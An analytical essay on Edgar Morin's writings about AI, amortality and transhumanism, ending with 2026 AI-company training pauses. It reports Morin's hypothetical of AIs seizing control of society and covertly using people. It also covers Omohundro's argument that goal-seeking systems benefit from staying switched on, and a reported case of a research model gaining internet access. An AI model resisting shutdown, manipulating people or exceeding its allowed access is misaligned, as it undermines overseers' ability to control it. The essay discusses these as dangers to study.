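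Reproduction and regeneration mattered to Morin because he used them in *The Method* to distinguish living things from artificial ones. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales explain in *Biography Edgar Morin* that he regarded even a single cell as a computing device, so computing alone could not distinguish the two. Living things can also generate, regenerate and repair themselves.

Morin's remark about programmes is less accurate today. Engineers choose a model's design, data and training goals, but training produces behaviour that nobody wrote down. Software can also reproduce more easily than a robot, because copying a file does not require building a body. A machine could therefore be hard to contain even if it failed his test for life.

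Morin's statements about the future are all conditional, and he begins with the hopeful ones. Machines would take over heavy, tedious and routine work, and tiny self-copying robots would help rid society of much of its industry and bureaucracy. Computers that no longer always obeyed binary logic might become collaborators people could argue with. People would then have time for the essential questions of their destiny.

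Morin then considers "the opposite hypothesis" (translated here), in which AIs free themselves from the humans who enslaved them and enslave those humans in turn. He imagines computers that have bodies, form societies, help one another, divide up tasks and act in the interest of AIs as a community. The worldwide network that began with the Internet would let them replace human minds and take control of the society-world, the planetary society that he hoped people would govern. He puts the decisive verbs in the French conditional and gives no date or probability.

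Morin doesn't explain why the machines would seek control. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a reason in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), arguing that a system pursuing almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and acquiring resources. Without such a reason, Morin's scenario gives little ground for expecting a takeover.

Morin then mentions Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had imagined humanity disappearing and AIs taking its place. Joy meant this as a warning. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), he wrote that people were entering the new century with no plan, no control and no brakes, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. His description closely resembles the pilotless ship, but Morin takes only the disappearance of humanity from Joy.

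Without going that far, Morin suggests that dominant AIs might need human qualities they lacked, and might use people who never suspected it. If he meant this literally, nobody could check it, because the people being used wouldn't know. The idea is easier to take seriously alongside a 2018 interview in CNRS Le Journal, *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe*, which doesn't mention AI. In it he said that human minds create gods, and that these gods, like ideas, then acquire immense power over their creators. Morin was an unbeliever, so he must have thought that this power worked through the believers. By analogy, machines could come to govern people who relied on them, even without being conscious or having a plan.

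### From amortality to transhumanism

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, were promising something Morin had once predicted himself. In *L'Homme et la Mort* (*Man and Death*, 1951), he expected science to bring about "amortality", meaning that people would no longer die of old age but could still die in accidents. He told Lévy, Goussault and Dagorn in *Construire des objets de connaissances* (2002) that he had probably made the forecast because he found the idea of death unbearable, having lost his mother as a child and many friends in the war.

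Morin also had scientific grounds, but the evidence was bad. Biologists such as Alexis Carrel had reported that cells could live indefinitely if kept fed, and Morin supposed that medicine would extend this ability to whole bodies. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead reported that normal human cells stop dividing after about fifty rounds, and nobody has managed to repeat Carrel's result.

Morin changed his mind for a different reason. At the Salk Institute in California in 1969 and 1970, he learned of Leslie Orgel's theory that cells inevitably accumulate errors as they turn genetic information into proteins. For the 1970 edition he kept the old final chapter and added a new one in which he disagreed with it. Some thirty years later the biologist Jean-Claude Ameisen told him that the first edition had been right. Researchers had found stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of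 cell, in adult bodies, and hoped to use them for repairs. Morin planned two more pages for the next edition. He was honest to revise his forecast each time the biology changed, but as a result readers never learned much from it beyond what biologists then believed.

By 2014 he accepted one part of transhumanism and feared the rest. Morin and Mazzeo (2014), in *Mai perdere la curiosità!*, a conversation for a new Italian edition of the book, discuss stem cells and artificial organs, and Morin grants that the hope of growing old in youthful health is well founded. He thought it would be good to be able to live to 120. (He reached 104.)

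But he rejects immortality. The sun will die, he argues, and so will any other sun humanity moves to. Bacteria and viruses keep developing resistance to drugs. A plane crash could still kill anyone, and he thinks people would find death harder to accept as bad luck than as everybody's fate. If people lived for five or six hundred years, overcrowding would prevent new births. Society would lose the new ideas that come with each generation, and people would lose the love of children.

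The sun's eventual death is no reason to reject living for a thousand years, and whether such long lives would cause overcrowding depends on birth rates. Women in much of Europe now have about 1.4 children each, so each generation is roughly a third smaller than the one before. Even if nobody died, such a population would level off at about three times the size of its first generation. The loss of new generations is a better argument against such long lives, and low birth rates strengthen it.

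Morin also worried about who would hold the new powers. He says a totalitarian government that controlled genetics and medicine might use them to make people who were happy to be slaves. He calls the enterprise "extremely dangerous" (translated here) because humanity does not yet control itself and lacks wisdom about its own destiny. This warning reflects his old idea of ambivalence and resembles his image of a spaceship without a pilot.

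Morin sounded harsher during the pandemic. In April 2020 he told Truong that the "euphoric madness" (translated here) of transhumanism took to an extreme the myths of the necessity of progress and of human mastery over nature and destiny. Two months later he told the French parliament's foreign affairs committee that the ambition to master nature, abolish death and travel the cosmos was a false myth, because people are part of the living nature they are trying to dominate (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, en visioconférence, de M. Edgar Morin, philosophe et sociologue*, 2020). Yet he also told Truong that medicine might delay death from ageing but could never prevent fatal accidents, keeping the distinction he drew in 1951.

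### AI in the later statements

Morin's later remarks about AI are short, and he makes most of them while discussing something else. Near the end of the 2014 conversation, he says that people may one day build intelligent and perhaps conscious robots. He includes them among uncoordinated developments going in every direction, then asks whether humanity can change course. This is nearly the same argument he makes with the spaceship image, but neither he nor Mazzeo mentions a ship or its engines.

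In the April 2020 interview, Morin says transhumanists predict that man "will control everything through artificial intelligence" (translated here). He objects that they expect too much control, and says people are both players and playthings, powerful and feeble. Fuller had placed a similar hope in computers in 1969.

Morin's clearest warning about AI came in an interview with the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica* on 16 July 2023. Ginori (2023) asked him about the most serious aspect of the recent riots in France over the killing of a teenager, Nahel. He replied that democracy was in retreat in France and other European countries, and added, without giving details, that there was a risk of "a society of control and submission" (translated here from the Portuguese) made possible by information technology and AI.

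Morin is more specific about the methods in a later interview, *Polycrises and the quest for a 'new way'* (Politique Internationale, 2024 or later), although he doesn't name AI. He warns of a "neo-totalitarianism" based on the police and on computer control of everyone through smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition. Facial recognition uses AI, so this is probably what he had feared in 2023.

Morin does not list AI among the ship's engines or connect it with the missing pilot in any of these statements. Commentators have linked other ideas of his to AI. De Vulpian and Dupoux-Couturier (2019), for example, open *Homo sapiens à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle* with a sentence from Morin's *Penser global* (2015), in which he says that the biological, technical and computing metamorphosis needs an ethical, cultural and social one to regulate, control and guide it. This comes close to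 a call for a pilot, but he refers to computing in general rather than to AI specifically.

The Pirelli Foundation's *Talking again about humanism, research and culture* likewise introduces a discussion of AI with Morin's call for a "regenerated humanism". Morin used nearly the same words in *La Repubblica* on 11 February 2024, in an article about profit, ecology and solidarity that does not mention AI.

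In *¿Miseria cognitiva o avance tecnológico?*, the teleSUR journalist Dueñas (2026) goes furthest, applying Morin's phrase "blind intelligence" to AI itself. Morin used the phrase for overspecialised knowledge that separates things from their surroundings and reduces them to what can be measured. The description partly fits AI, since language models turn experience into statistics. The charge of overspecialisation fits less well, because the same model can answer questions about law, biology and poetry. It may connect these subjects badly, but that is a different fault from keeping them separate.

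Including AI in the spaceship image is therefore an interpretation of Morin. The image wouldn't need a fifth engine, because science and technique produce AI and companies develop it for profit. The takeover Morin imagined in 2001 fits less easily, because machines that controlled the society-world would be the ship's pilot. The transhumanists of 2020 also expect AI to put someone in control. The image covers the danger of having no pilot, but not the danger of having the wrong one.

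### Dangers that need different remedies

The danger in the 2001 scenario is that machines escape control. The remedies are largely technical, such as testing systems, isolating them and keeping the ability to switch them off.

Since *Earth-Homeland*, Morin had warned of people reasoning like machines, a danger that doesn't depend on AI. In the February article, Morin (2024) wrote that the rule of profit and calculation, including statistics, growth figures and opinion polls, ignores people's real needs. He added that the pursuit of profitability makes people behave like robots at work, and that the resulting burnout and illness reduce profitability. He wanted employers to rely on workers' personality and sense of responsibility instead. In the April 2020 interview, he said that thinking that separates and reduces things "holds the controls" (translated here) in politics and economics. On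 that account, the ship does have something like a pilot in this bad habit of thought, which an off switch for machines would not correct.

AI may worsen this habit if people let it judge for them, as Dueñas fears, or weaken the habit by taking over the calculating, as Morin hoped in 2001. The result depends on what people do with the time and attention they save. An employer can use the same software to relieve staff of paperwork or to time everything they do.

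Morin does not directly connect AI with the third danger, technology driven by profit. His nearest example is medicine. He told Truong that some leading scientists had ties to the drug industry, whose lobbies could inspire campaigns to ridicule unorthodox ideas. He had just mentioned hydroxychloroquine, the treatment promoted by Didier Raoult, which large trials soon found did not help patients hospitalized with Covid-19. Profit can distort research, but a financial interest on one side of a dispute doesn't make the other side right. With AI, the danger is that a company sells a system before it understands the risks, because a rival would otherwise sell one first. Making the machine perfectly obedient would not prevent this, since it would obey the company.

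In 2023 Morin warned of a society of control and submission, which is a different danger from these. In such a society, the machines work as intended and a government uses them on its own people. Better control over machines would make that government stronger. Protection has to come from courts, elections and limits on surveillance, which is presumably why he raised the subject while talking about the decline of democracy.

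### The pauses of 2026

Morin died before AI companies slowed down their own work in the autumn of 2026, so testing his image against these decisions extends it to a case he never discussed.

"Managing frontier AI risk" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.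 Anthropic also suspended general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

These decisions are evidence against taking "uncontrolled" literally. Managers at both companies stopped expensive work, and Anthropic presumably gave up some sales by holding models back, so profit does not always determine what companies do. But stopping or delaying work is only part of steering. Morin wanted institutions that set limits for everyone, whereas each company set its own limit and decided when to lift it.

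The effect on the industry's speed also seems small. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model, but a low number is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals could keep training.

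However, the length of the delay may be the wrong way to judge a pause, because a company that repairs a fault during a short stop makes its work safer even if it finishes only slightly later. OpenAI's new rule on internet access is a correction of this kind. Morin expected people who steer to watch for mistakes and correct them. The rule deals mainly with the danger of machines escaping control, and it does not change the commercial race or limit what governments do with AI.

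So a single company that slows down is better described as handling its own part of the ship carefully than as piloting the whole. Such restraint could still lead to piloting, as the biologists' voluntary pause of 1974 led to government rules on gene-splicing. The European Union's AI Act has placed safety duties on the makers of the most powerful AI models since August 2025, and the EU can restrict what those companies offer in Europe. But it cannot stop a training run in California.
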